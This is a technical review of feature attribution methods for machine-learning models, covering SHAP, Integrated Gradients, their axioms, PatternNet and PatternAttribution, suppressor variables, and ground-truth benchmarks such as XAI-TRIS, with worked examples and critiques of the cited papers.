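The evidence on how often rankings change is mixed. According to the abstract, ranking a correlated pair "reduces to a coin flip", and one pair in a breast cancer dataset did switch order in 48% of comparisons. But in simulated data with groups of five correlated features, the rate for single models was only 16% to 19%, perhaps because models trained on the same sample share its accidental differences between features. The paper's formula also overestimates how much gradient-boosted trees favour one feature over another correlated with it. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, while the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

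The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and its May 2026 version names no journal or conference. They checked the core theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property. The paper also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

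The proposed remedy is to train many models, average their scores, and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to trust. Averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals in the simulations to 3–4%, although one pair in the breast cancer data still switched 30% of the time and needed 50 models. Whether averaging is an improvement depends on what the user wants to explain. A ranking that changes with the random seed is a poor guide to patterns in the data, but an explanation of one model isn't wrong just because a retrained model would have a different one.

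### Do the axioms force similar scores?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the usual axioms are too restrictive. If a model uses only feature j, completeness and the dummy property give that feature the whole difference between the output and the baseline output. Adding linearity fixes feature j's score in every linear model at wj(xj − x′j). Any smooth model is the sum of a linear model and a remainder that depends on the smooth model's curvature. Each feature's score is therefore its gradient component times xj − x′j, plus its score for the remainder.

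Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the remainder's scores are small when the curvature is small, provided small changes in a model's outputs cause only small changes in its scores. They conclude that any method satisfying the axioms resembles gradient times input and may share its faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

This conclusion is too strong for highly curved models. The function x1¹⁰⁰x2 has second derivatives as large as 9,900, so the bound allows almost any scores, and Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do give different scores for it. The paper suggests smoothing the sharp corners of ReLU networks, but the curvature then grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original.

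The theorem's proviso also excludes Integrated Gradients. The function 0.01 · sin(10,000(x1 − x2)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but for an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 100 and −100. When the curvature is low, the theorem's conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients, for the simpler reason that the gradient barely changes along the line from the baseline to the input.

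Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom and build attributions from indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The user chooses the attributions for these functions. Sums of the functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded region, so under a continuity condition, linearity determines the attributions for the whole model. Different choices for the boxes lead to different existing methods, including averages of the output with one feature fixed.

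In Taimeskhanov and Garreau's two-feature example, the score of x1 is the average output when x1 keeps its value and x2 ranges evenly from 0 to 1. For the model f = x1 and the input (1, 1), this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.5, even though the model ignores x2. Their framework allows the user to subtract the average output of 0.5 from both scores, which brings x2's score to 0. But the user needs a reason to subtract it, and the natural one is the dummy property, one of the axioms they set out to avoid.

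### Value choices behind uniqueness theorems

A uniqueness theorem shows only that a method follows from certain preferences, but it may persuade a user that the method is objectively correct. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, make this criticism using feminist epistemology, which holds that knowledge depends on the knower's situation and purposes. They ask for whom, and for what purpose, the axioms are desirable. They note that even game theorists described some of Shapley's axioms as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

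Hancox-Li and Kumar's main example is completeness. In a linear model with independent features, each feature has a separate effect, so it makes sense for the effects to add up. When features interact, dividing the output into separate shares hides the interaction. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that this simplification may suit some purposes, but think a theorem makes it look like a neutral requirement. They would rather start by studying what particular users need. They cite one user study in which SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and another in which its explanations fitted people's intuitions well.

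*Feature Importance* (2023) raises a similar objection from statistics, asking why importance should be additive and what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. For SHAP scores of a single prediction, it means that adding the feature raises the output by 7.2 units on average over all orders in which the features can be added. It is less clear whether anyone needs to know this average.

Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that proofs avoid the ambiguity of experiments, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms. Axioms also make value choices easier to dispute. Frye and colleagues could reject symmetry because Shapley had stated it as a separate condition. The preferences built into a heuristic such as LIME's weighting are harder to find. The criticism of how people use uniqueness theorems seems right, but it isn't a reason to stop stating axioms.

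### Choosing features by their scores

The axioms can be counterproductive for feature selection, which aims to find a small set of features that predicts well. Researchers have used Shapley values for this purpose, as in *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020). In *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use small counterexamples to argue that the axioms may work against the goals of selection.

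Suppose x1 and x2 are identical features that add 10 points of accuracy whether a model uses one or both, while x3 always adds 4. Efficiency and symmetry force the copies to split their 10 points, so the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Picking the two features with the highest values selects both copies and gains 10 points, but picking x1 and x3 would gain 14. Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but someone choosing features needs to know which combination gains the most accuracy.

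According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), methods that directly select a set of features satisfy conditions similar to symmetry and the null-player axiom, but apparently nothing like efficiency or linearity, and these conditions don't single out one method.

Some critics reject the obvious reply to Fryer and colleagues, that a method for attribution needn't suit selection because the tasks are different. They reject it even for explanations of single predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some set of features that accounts for the prediction without redundancy, and objects that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), considers the reply that the two approaches measure different things, but doubts that the scores could have any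 meaning that wouldn't mislead people.

That goes too far. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise, where the features are independent and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 0), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant by the critics' definition. Its SHAP value is −1/8, because learning that x2 is 0 lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2 if x1 is unknown and has no effect if x1 is known, and SHAP averages these two changes. The score describes the model correctly, but it would mislead a user who assumed that every feature with a non-zero score is part of the reason for the prediction.

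## How PatternNet and PatternAttribution separate signal from distractor

Unlike SHAP and Integrated Gradients, PatternNet and PatternAttribution assume that each input is generated as the sum of a signal, which carries information about the output, and a distractor, which the model must cancel out. In the two-feature example, where x1 = y + e, x2 = e and f(x) = x1 − x2, the input (3, 2) is the sum of the signal (1, 0) and the distractor (2, 2). The model outputs 1 for the signal and 0 for the distractor. Both methods try to learn this split from data so that only the signal gets credit.

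### Filters and patterns

The idea comes from neuroimaging. Researchers often train a linear classifier to tell from brain recordings which task a person is doing, and take large weights as a sign that those channels are related to the task. Haufe and colleagues give several examples where this inference is wrong. In one, the average of channel 1 differs between two tasks and the average of channel 2 doesn't. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the task, and channel 2 only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, but it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Similarly, a classifier that subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it gives a large weight to the earlier period, which contains no information about the stimulus.

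Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector w a filter, because it shows how to extract the output from the data. To find out where the output shows up in the data, they use a model that runs in the opposite direction:

x = a·ŷ + ε, where ŷ = w·x.

The vector a is the pattern, and the noise ε must be uncorrelated with the output ŷ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŷ removes the noise and leaves cov[x, ŷ] = a·var(ŷ), so

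a = cov[x, ŷ] / var(ŷ).

For a given filter and dataset, this is the only pattern that meets the condition. In the two-feature example, the output equals y, which has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with x1 and 0 with x2. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), while the filter is (1, −1).

Haufe and colleagues used a simulation to show how much a model's filter (its weights) and its pattern can differ. They generated 100 datasets with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained three logistic regressions on each dataset. The weights' correlation with the true signal pattern was 0.44 without regularization (a penalty on large weights), and 0.65 and 0.76 with two common kinds. For the patterns calculated from the same models, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.99.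 All the filters had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal.

They also tested the idea on EEG recordings from a person resting with closed eyes. The physics of the head limits how the signal from a single brain source can spread across the scalp. A single source explained each of five patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the physical model doesn't depend on the definition of a pattern.

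Forcing most of the weights to zero does not make them a reliable guide to where the signal is, because a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal present in many channels. The weights can stand in for the pattern only if the features are uncorrelated with each other, which is rare in brain data.

For a least-squares model, the pattern is proportional to the features' covariances with the target, which require no trained model to calculate. In the simulation, these covariances recovered the signal about as well as the patterns did. The pattern of a well-fitted linear model therefore mostly describes the data. For example, if x1 and x2 are identical, the models f = x1 and f = x2 have the same pattern, (1, 1), even though each ignores a different feature.

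### Why the weights follow the distractor

The filter (1, −1) must give zero for every distractor, so it is perpendicular to the direction (1, 1) in which the distractor varies. If the second channel picks up the disturbance at half strength, so that x2 = e/2, the filter becomes (1, −2), although the signal is unchanged. If instead the disturbance stays at full strength but the signal also reaches the second channel, so that x2 = y/2 + e, the filter becomes (2, −2), which has the same direction as the original and twice the length.

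With two features and one distractor, the distractor determines the direction of the weight vector and the signal determines only its length. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020), which combines patterns with Integrated Gradients, does not limit this claim to two features. But with more features, many weight vectors can cancel the same distractor, and the best choice among them also depends on the signal. Haufe and colleagues more cautiously describe a filter as a trade-off between amplifying the signal and suppressing the noise.

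### Three things an explanation could show

Kindermans and colleagues applied this analysis to deep learning in the paper that introduced PatternNet. They require an explanation method to be correct for linear models first, and LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the related DeConvNet all fail this test. Whether a method is correct depends on what its explanations are supposed to show, and they distinguish three possibilities.

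- The function is the operation that extracts the output from the input. For a linear model, this is the filter w, which is also the gradient.
- The signal is the part of the input that carries the output. For a linear model, it is the pattern times the output, a·y.
- The attribution is the amount that each component of the signal contributes to the output. For a linear model, it is w ⊙ a·y, where ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry.

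In the two-feature example, the function's gradient is (1, −1), while the signal and the attribution are both (1, 0). The gradient therefore describes the function correctly, and is wrong only if someone reads it as the signal or the attribution.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that older methods also contain an implicit rule for estimating the signal. LRP's basic rule treats the whole input as signal. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation assume the signal lies in the direction of the weights, which gives the estimate S(x) = w·y/(w·w). PatternNet uses the direction of the pattern instead. The table shows all three rules for the input (3, 2).

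| Signal estimator | Signal | Distractor | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Weight-based | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

Each signal gives an output of 1 and each attribution sums to 1, so completeness doesn't distinguish the three rules. The weight-based rule assigns half the attribution to the noise channel. The whole-input rule keeps the distractor, which adds (2, −2) to the attribution. These two numbers cancel in the model's output, but a heat map shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues think this is why LRP's heat maps look noisy.

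### A measure of how well the signal is separated

The requirement that the signal produce the output, w·S(x) = y, is too weak to identify the signal, because any vector u that isn't perpendicular to w satisfies it after rescaling, with S(x) = u·y/(w·u). For the input (3, 2), for instance, (0, −1) meets the requirement even though it puts the entire signal in the noise channel.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a second test, which asks whether any trace of the output remains in what the estimator discards. They define the quality of an estimator S as

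ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))).

The residual x − S(x) is the estimated distractor. The maximum over all weight vectors v measures how well the best linear model could predict y from the distractor. A good estimator leaves a residual uncorrelated with y, so ρ = 1. In the example, the weight-based rule leaves a residual of e + y/2 in both features. Its correlation with y is 0.45, so ρ is about 0.55. The pattern leaves a residual of e in both features, which is unrelated to y, so ρ is 1.

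This measure penalizes signal that ends up in the distractor, but not distractor that ends up in the signal. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt, 2018) demonstrates this with the estimator S(x) = s + m·d, which adds m times the true distractor to the true signal. With m = 2, it gives (5, 4) for our input, which is a poor estimate, but ρ is still 1 because the residual, −d, is uncorrelated with y. The measure also doesn't penalize the whole-input rule, because that rule leaves no residual.

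Harbecke and colleagues propose a new criterion that replaces the 1 in the formula with the highest correlation that any linear model of S(x) can achieve with the output. This doesn't solve the problem, because the filter w is one such model and cancels the extra noise just as it cancels the noise in the input. For (5, 4), it gives 5 − 4 = 1. For every estimator that satisfies w·S(x) = y, the new term is therefore 1 and the new criterion equals the old one. PatternNet keeps noise out of the signal through a separate assumption about the signal's form.

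### Deriving the estimators

An estimator gets the best possible ρ if its residual has no covariance with the output, cov[x − S(x), y] = 0. Rearranging gives

cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y].

Many estimators satisfy this equation, so Kindermans and colleagues restrict the form of S. Their linear estimator assumes that the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = a·y. Substituting this into the equation gives cov[x, y] = a·var(y), so a = cov[x, y]/var(y). Haufe and colleagues derived the same pattern, a, from a different starting point. Because y is the neuron's output and not the target, estimating the pattern requires inputs but no labels.

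The pattern depends on the data as well as the model, unlike Integrated Gradients scores with a fixed baseline. When x2 only cancels noise in x1, the model f = x1 − x2 has the pattern (1, 0) and, for an output of 1, the attribution (1, 0). If x1 and x2 are instead independent with equal variances and the target is x1 − x2, the best model is still f = x1 − x2, but the pattern becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the attribution becomes (0.5, 0.5).

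The linear estimator can give the wrong pattern in networks with ReLUs. During training, the weights need to cancel the distractor only when the neuron is active, because otherwise the output is zero. The relation between input and output may therefore differ on the two sides of zero. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −1) and receives (y + e, e) when its value y before the ReLU is positive, but (e, e − y) when y is negative. The signal is in the first feature when the neuron is active and in the second when it isn't. If y and e are again independent standard normal variables, the linear estimator averages the two cases and gives a pattern of (0.5, −0.5), which is wrong for both.

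The two-component estimator uses one pattern, a₊, when the neuron is active and another, a₋, when it isn't. The formula for the active case is

a₊ = c₊ / (w·c₊), where c₊ = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y].

E₊ is the average over inputs that activate the neuron, while E[y] is the average over all inputs. The vector c₊ is the contribution of the active cases to the covariance between x and y, and dividing by w·c₊ makes the estimated signal produce the right output. The formula for a₋ is the same, but uses the inactive cases. In the example, the formulas give a₊ = (1, 0) and a₋ = (0, −1), which are both correct. If the relation between input and output is the same on both sides of zero, both patterns equal the linear one.

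In this example, the linear estimator leaves a residual of e + |y|/2 in each feature. The residual still contains information about y but is uncorrelated with y, because |y| is equally large for positive and negative values. So ρ is 1 for the linear estimator even though its pattern is wrong, and ρ can't be used to detect that the second component is needed.

### From single neurons to a whole network

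Both methods explain a deep network with a backward pass like the one that computes the gradient, and inactive ReLUs still block whatever reaches them. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights w with its pattern a₊ to estimate the signal in the input. PatternAttribution replaces w with w ⊙ a₊ to produce attribution scores. According to *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, this multiplication scales down weights that mainly cancel the distractor and preserves those that amplify or conserve the signal. In the two-feature example, it turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 0).

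PatternAttribution is also a version of the deep Taylor decomposition, a generalization of LRP. That method chooses a root point for each neuron, an input at which the neuron's output is zero, and credits the difference between the actual input and the root point. PatternAttribution uses the estimated distractor as the root point. In the example, the root point is (2, 2), so the method credits the remaining (1, 0). Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) had already argued in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* that each choice of root point implies an assumption about the data. A root point of zero, as in LRP, implies that the data contain no noise.

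For a single neuron, the entries of w ⊙ a₊ add up to 1, so the scores add up to the output. This doesn't guarantee completeness for a whole network, because PatternAttribution can send part of the score to an inactive ReLU, which then blocks it.

The patterns don't depend on the input being explained. For a linear model, PatternAttribution therefore gives every input the same scores, scaled by the model's output for that input. In a deep network, the relative sizes of the scores can differ between two inputs only if the inputs activate different neurons.

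### The experiments on ImageNet

Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. They used a version that others had already trained on ImageNet photographs. They estimated the patterns on the first half of the training images and fitted the vectors v for the quality measure on the second half. All the results come from the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in either step.

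Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. Measuring ρ took about 24 hours for each estimator, since every neuron needs its own v. Once the patterns exist, an explanation takes one backward pass. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) explains the same network with 32 gradient evaluations for Integrated Gradients and 1,000 runs of the model for LIME.

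The first experiment measured ρ in each layer for four estimators, and the paper plots the results in a bar chart without printed values. Random directions removed almost no information about the output from the residual. The weight-based estimator removed some in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The linear and two-component estimators did much better in every layer. They performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers.

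The poor result for the weights is good evidence that they don't point in the direction of the signal in a deep network either. The good results for the patterns are less impressive, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by maximizing ρ. These results mainly show that the patterns carry over to new images.

It is also unclear why the linear estimator did worse in the dense layers. Kindermans and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs, but by construction the linear estimator leaves no covariance with y in the data used to fit it, with or without ReLUs. The cause may be sampling error, since the first dense layer has 25,088 inputs, which gives v many ways to pick up small covariances that remain in new images.

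The second experiment tested attributions for the whole network. The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the scores within each patch and ranked the patches. Starting with the highest-scoring patch, they replaced one patch at a time with its average colour and recorded the probability that the network assigned to its original choice. After 100 steps, they had replaced about 16% of the image. If the scores are good, the probability should fall quickly.

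The classifier's confidence fell fastest for the two-component estimator, by a large margin. The whole-input rule came second, just ahead of the weight-based rule. The linear estimator beat only a random ordering.

This result is awkward for the argument behind the method. The linear estimator solves the two-feature example perfectly, while both rules that beat it here fail that example. It also has a much better ρ than the weight-based rule. So neither correctness on a linear model nor a high ρ for single neurons ensures a good result on this test, and only the two-component estimator did well on everything.

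The test also doesn't measure what PatternAttribution is supposed to find. Suppose e is −2 in the two-feature example, so that the input is (−1, −2) and the output is still 1. PatternAttribution ranks x1 first, but replacing x1 with its average of zero raises the output to 2, while replacing x2 lowers it to −1. LRP ranks x2 first here, so it would score better on the test, even though x2 contains only noise. The experiment shows that PatternAttribution finds patches that VGG-16 relies on, but it can't show that those patches contain signal rather than distractor.

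### Judging by the look of the images

The paper's first experiment concerns single neurons and its second concerns attributions, but no experiment measures the quality of PatternNet's signal for the network as a whole. Kindermans and colleagues judge by eye when they claim that PatternNet produces better visualizations than DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, and that PatternAttribution produces the crispest heat maps. They compare all the estimators on one photograph and several methods on six randomly chosen ones. They note with approval that PatternNet recovers something close to the original image, but the whole-input rule, which they criticize for including the distractor, reproduces the original exactly.

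The 2016 paper shows how flexible such judgments can be. It tested an early version of the method on handwritten digits with added noise. The heat maps gave more importance to the black area around a digit than to the digit itself, and concentrated on the middle of the image. Kindermans and colleagues considered the focus on the middle reasonable because digits differ there, but they might have found a reason to approve of the opposite result too. They acknowledged that reliable evaluation would need benchmarks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

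Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to a network that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Word pairs with a clear sentiment got high scores and uninformative words got low ones, and the researchers considered these scores meaningful. They also found that every highlighted word had a highlighted neighbour. This is probably due more to the network's design than to the reviews, because each filter in its first layer takes two neighbouring words as input.

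### When the assumptions fail

The most serious assumption is that one can estimate a pattern for each neuron separately and then combine the patterns. This can fail even for a two-layer linear model. Suppose a network first computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and then outputs h1 − 2·h2, which equals x1 − x2. The output neuron's pattern is (1, 0), because h1 = y + 2e contains the signal and h2 = e doesn't, so the backward pass sends the whole score to h1. But most of the variance in h1 comes from the distractor e. The pattern for h1 is cov[x, h1]/var(h1) = (0.6, 0.4), and since its weights are (1, 1), PatternNet and PatternAttribution both give (0.6, 0.4) for an output of 1, even though x2 contains no signal.

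The noise channel gets 40% of the credit, although the function and the data are the same as before. PatternNet treats e as part of the signal when it analyzes h1 alone, and e becomes a distractor only in the next layer. Both methods therefore violate implementation invariance. They also fail the requirement that Kindermans and colleagues apply to other methods, unless "linear model" means a model with a single layer.

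Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in trained networks. A neuron's linear pattern is its weight vector multiplied by the covariance matrix of its inputs, then rescaled. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix pulls it towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the patterns of different neurons in a layer become more alike. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the strongest direction shared by the patterns was more than six times as strong as the second strongest. Sixt and colleagues accept that a method for recovering signal may be meant to converge on one direction. But this convergence also means that PatternNet's picture may depend more on how images vary in general than on the class being explained. In their tests, even PatternAttribution's heat maps hardly changed, apart from their sign, when they randomized the last layer's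 weights.

Patterns also depend on how well the model has learned to cancel the distractor. Suppose training stops early at f = x1 − 0.5·x2. The output is then y + 0.5e, which still contains noise, and the pattern is (1.2, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues warn about this and recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Wilming and colleagues prove that the pattern assigns exactly zero to a suppressor in a two-feature classification problem, but they assume the best possible classifier.

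Calculating the covariance between each input feature and the network's final output avoids the problem with layers by ignoring them. For the two-layer network above, this gives (1, 0) again. But covariance detects only linear relations. If a network outputs x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance is zero, even though x completely determines the output.

For nonlinear models, Haufe and colleagues point to the feature importance ranking measure, which Zien and colleagues proposed in 2009. It measures how much the average output varies across the values of a feature. The suppressor x2 gets zero because the average output is zero for every value of x2, while the x in x² gets a positive score. The measure keeps the main advantage of patterns without assuming linearity or treating neurons separately, but it gives one score per feature for a whole dataset, so it can't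 explain a single prediction.

Finally, estimating patterns requires data from the model's training distribution, which a user who has only the model may not have. Using other data can change the attributions. For f = x1 − x2 from the original example, a pattern estimated on data with independent features would give the noise channel half the credit.

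## Tests on data where the right answer is known

Researchers who generate their own data know which features carry information about the target, so they can check whether a method assigns importance to any others. The standard is the statistical association property, which allows non-zero scores only for features associated with the target y.

Haufe and colleagues (2026) base their case for the property on how people use the scores. A doctor compares the highlighted features with medical knowledge before trusting a diagnosis, and a scientist treats them as leads for further study. Both assume that a highlighted feature is related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues don't think expert judgement can replace data with known answers, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that relies on a pattern nobody has noticed yet.

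No method can satisfy both the statistical association property and sensitivity(a), one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. Take f = x1 − x2 from the two-feature example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0, 2). The baseline and input differ only in x2, and the output falls from 0 to −2, so sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for x2. But x2 is independent of y, so the statistical association property requires a score of zero.

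### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of about a dozen methods for one small classification problem. The target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x1 = y + e1,  x2 = e2,

where the noise terms are normally distributed with standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The best classifier predicts the sign of

f(x) = x1 − k·x2, where k = c·s1/s2.

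The paper also rescales the weights, but this doesn't change which scores are zero. If the two noise terms are identical, k is 1 and the problem becomes the two-feature example, except that y takes only two values. The numbers below are for that case, with s1 = s2 = 1.

The gradient is (1, −k), so it gives x2 a nonzero score whenever the noise terms are correlated. LIME does the same, because its coefficients for a linear model are roughly proportional to the weights. Keeping only the highest-scoring features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor, because it can have the larger weight.

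Integrated Gradients gives x2 a score of −k(x2 − x′2), which is zero only if x2 equals its baseline, x′2. Interventional SHAP gives it −k·x2, which is zero only if x2 equals its average of zero. Conditional SHAP gives x2 half the difference between the actual output and the average output for inputs with the same x1. That is zero only if x2 equals its expected value given x1.

Other methods that fail measure errors or search for changes to the input:

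- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the error rises. Shuffling x2 stops it from cancelling the noise in x1 and also adds unrelated noise, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x1 raises it to 4.
- Pixel flipping removes a feature instead, here by setting its weight to zero. Removing x2 raises the error to 1, and removing x1 raises it to 2.
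- A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. From (3, 2), the nearest point on the decision boundary is (2.5, 2.5), so the explanation recommends raising x2 as well as lowering x1. Raising x2 changes the model's output but has no effect on y.

Researchers also use pixel flipping to judge other methods, so a method that credits x2 will look faithful on that test.

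Shapley values depend on the value function. One option is R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. Retraining the model for each set of features gives an R² of 1/2 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone and 1 with both, so x1 gets 3/4 and x2 gets 1/4. Wilming and colleagues obtain a negative score for x2 because they fix the length of the weight vector, but the score is non-zero in both cases. They also consider a version without retraining, which multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the target and gives x2 a score of zero.

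The pattern also gives the suppressor zero. Up to a scaling factor, the scores are the covariances of the features with the output:

cov[x2, f] = c·s1·s2 − k·s2² = 0

cov[x1, f] = (1 + s1²) − k·c·s1·s2 = 1 + s1²(1 − c²)

The paper omits the leading 1, the variance of y, from the second result. This can't be right, because for c = 1 the printed formula would give x1 a score of zero too, even though the output then equals y. The paper's formulas for Integrated Gradients and the counterfactual point also contain errors, but none of these errors affects which methods assign importance to the suppressor.

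The feature importance ranking measure passes too, and so does the M-plot, a graph of the average output for each value of a feature.

Wilming and colleagues credit these successes to the methods' use of the training data, but this is only part of the explanation, since conditional SHAP and permutation importance also use the data. The successful methods relate one feature at a time to the output or the target while the other features vary as they do in the data. The best classifier removes everything related to x2 from its output, so these methods find no relationship between the two.

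Real suppressors are rarely exactly independent of the target, and the property only constrains the scores of features that are. If x2 were e + 0.01·y, it would be associated with y, so the property would allow it any score. Wilming and colleagues concede that the correct score is unclear in that case.

### Three linear cases

A method that passes the suppressor test can do badly on other simple problems. The table compares three methods on linear models whose features all have mean zero.

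| Case | Output | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor: f = x1 − x2, x = (3, 2) | 1 | (3, −2) | (1.25, −0.25) | (1, 0) |
| Unused correlated feature: f = x1, x = (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Independent features: f = x1 + x2, x = (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the suppressor case, conditional SHAP uses the average output given each set of known features. If only x2 = 2 is known, x1 averages 2 and the output averages 0. If only x1 = 3 is known, x2 averages 1.5 and the output averages 1.5. Feature x1 therefore adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.25. Feature x2 adds 0 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, for an average of −0.25.

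In the second case, the features have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, which gives a pattern of (1, 0.8). PatternNet's estimate of the signal is also (1, 0.8), so it highlights the second feature, which the model ignores. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weights (1, 0), so the second feature gets an attribution of zero.

When the features are independent, the two versions of SHAP agree, and each score is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. If both features have a variance of 1, each has a covariance of 1 with the output, whose variance is 2. The pattern is therefore (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by the weights and the output of 2 gives scores of (1, 1).

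Every set of scores in the table adds up to the output, so completeness doesn't distinguish between the methods. Interventional SHAP describes the model's formula correctly in all three cases, but gives the suppressor a large score. Conditional SHAP reduces that score, though not to zero, and also gives the unused feature a score of 0.4. The statistical association property doesn't rule out this 0.4, because if the model predicts well, the unused feature is also associated with the target.

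PatternAttribution is the only one of the three that gives the suppressor zero, but it largely fails to explain the individual input. In the last case, x2 is at its average and contributes nothing to the difference from the average output, yet it gets half the credit. The inputs (0, 2) and (5, −3) would both get scores of (1, 1). In the suppressor case, the input (0, 2) gives an output of −2, and PatternAttribution assigns all of it to x1, which is at its average.

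### A benchmark with linear data

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* places the signal in the two left corners of an 8-by-8 image and a distractor in the two upper corners, nearly the same layout as in the 2013 simulation by Haufe and colleagues. Correlated noise covers the whole image. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right.

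The researchers then ranked the pixels by the absolute size of their scores. Their main measure is the probability that a pixel with signal ranks above one without, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. A second measure uses only the highest-scoring pixels, because a model may not need every informative pixel and a method shouldn't be penalized for leaving some out. The methods ranked similarly on both measures.

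Every method performed at chance when there was no signal. As the signal grew stronger, the pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the feature importance ranking measure approached perfect scores. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, although the researchers used a setting of SHAP that accounts for correlations.

The pattern was almost certain to score best, because a pixel counts as important if the signal pattern is non-zero there, and the method estimates exactly that pattern. The other methods' mistakes are more informative. In the paper's example, permutation importance and LRP assigned much less importance to the corner with only signal than to the corner with only distractor, so someone using them to find the source of the signal would have looked on the wrong side of the image. These errors got worse in a second experiment,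 where the classifier had to rely more on the distractor because there was no clean lower-left corner.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution showed the weakness listed in the last row of the table. Their heat maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. The researchers suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these explanations.

### Shapes on a noisy background

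Linear data can't show how well methods work on the problems people use deep networks for. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) therefore introduced a benchmark built from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes in Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels and poses one of four classification problems.

- Linear: a T shape near the top left indicates one class, and an L shape near the bottom right indicates the other.
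- Multiplicative: the shapes have the same positions, but they scale the background noise instead of adding to it.
- Translations and rotations: the T or the L can appear anywhere in the image and in any of four orientations.
- Exclusive-or: both shapes appear in every image. The class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it) or opposite signs.

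The correct answer is the set of pixels that the shapes cover. In the linear and multiplicative problems, it includes the positions of both shapes in every image, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise and greyscale photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape then has nearly the same noise as a pixel inside it, and a model can use the outside pixel to remove noise from the inside one. Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and tested sixteen explanation methods on models with at least 80% accuracy. They also included four baselines that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

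Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random scores and the edge detectors. This result is damaging because an edge detector contains no information about what a model has learned. However, tetrominoes have clear edges, so the comparison favours edge detectors more than a test with blurred objects would.

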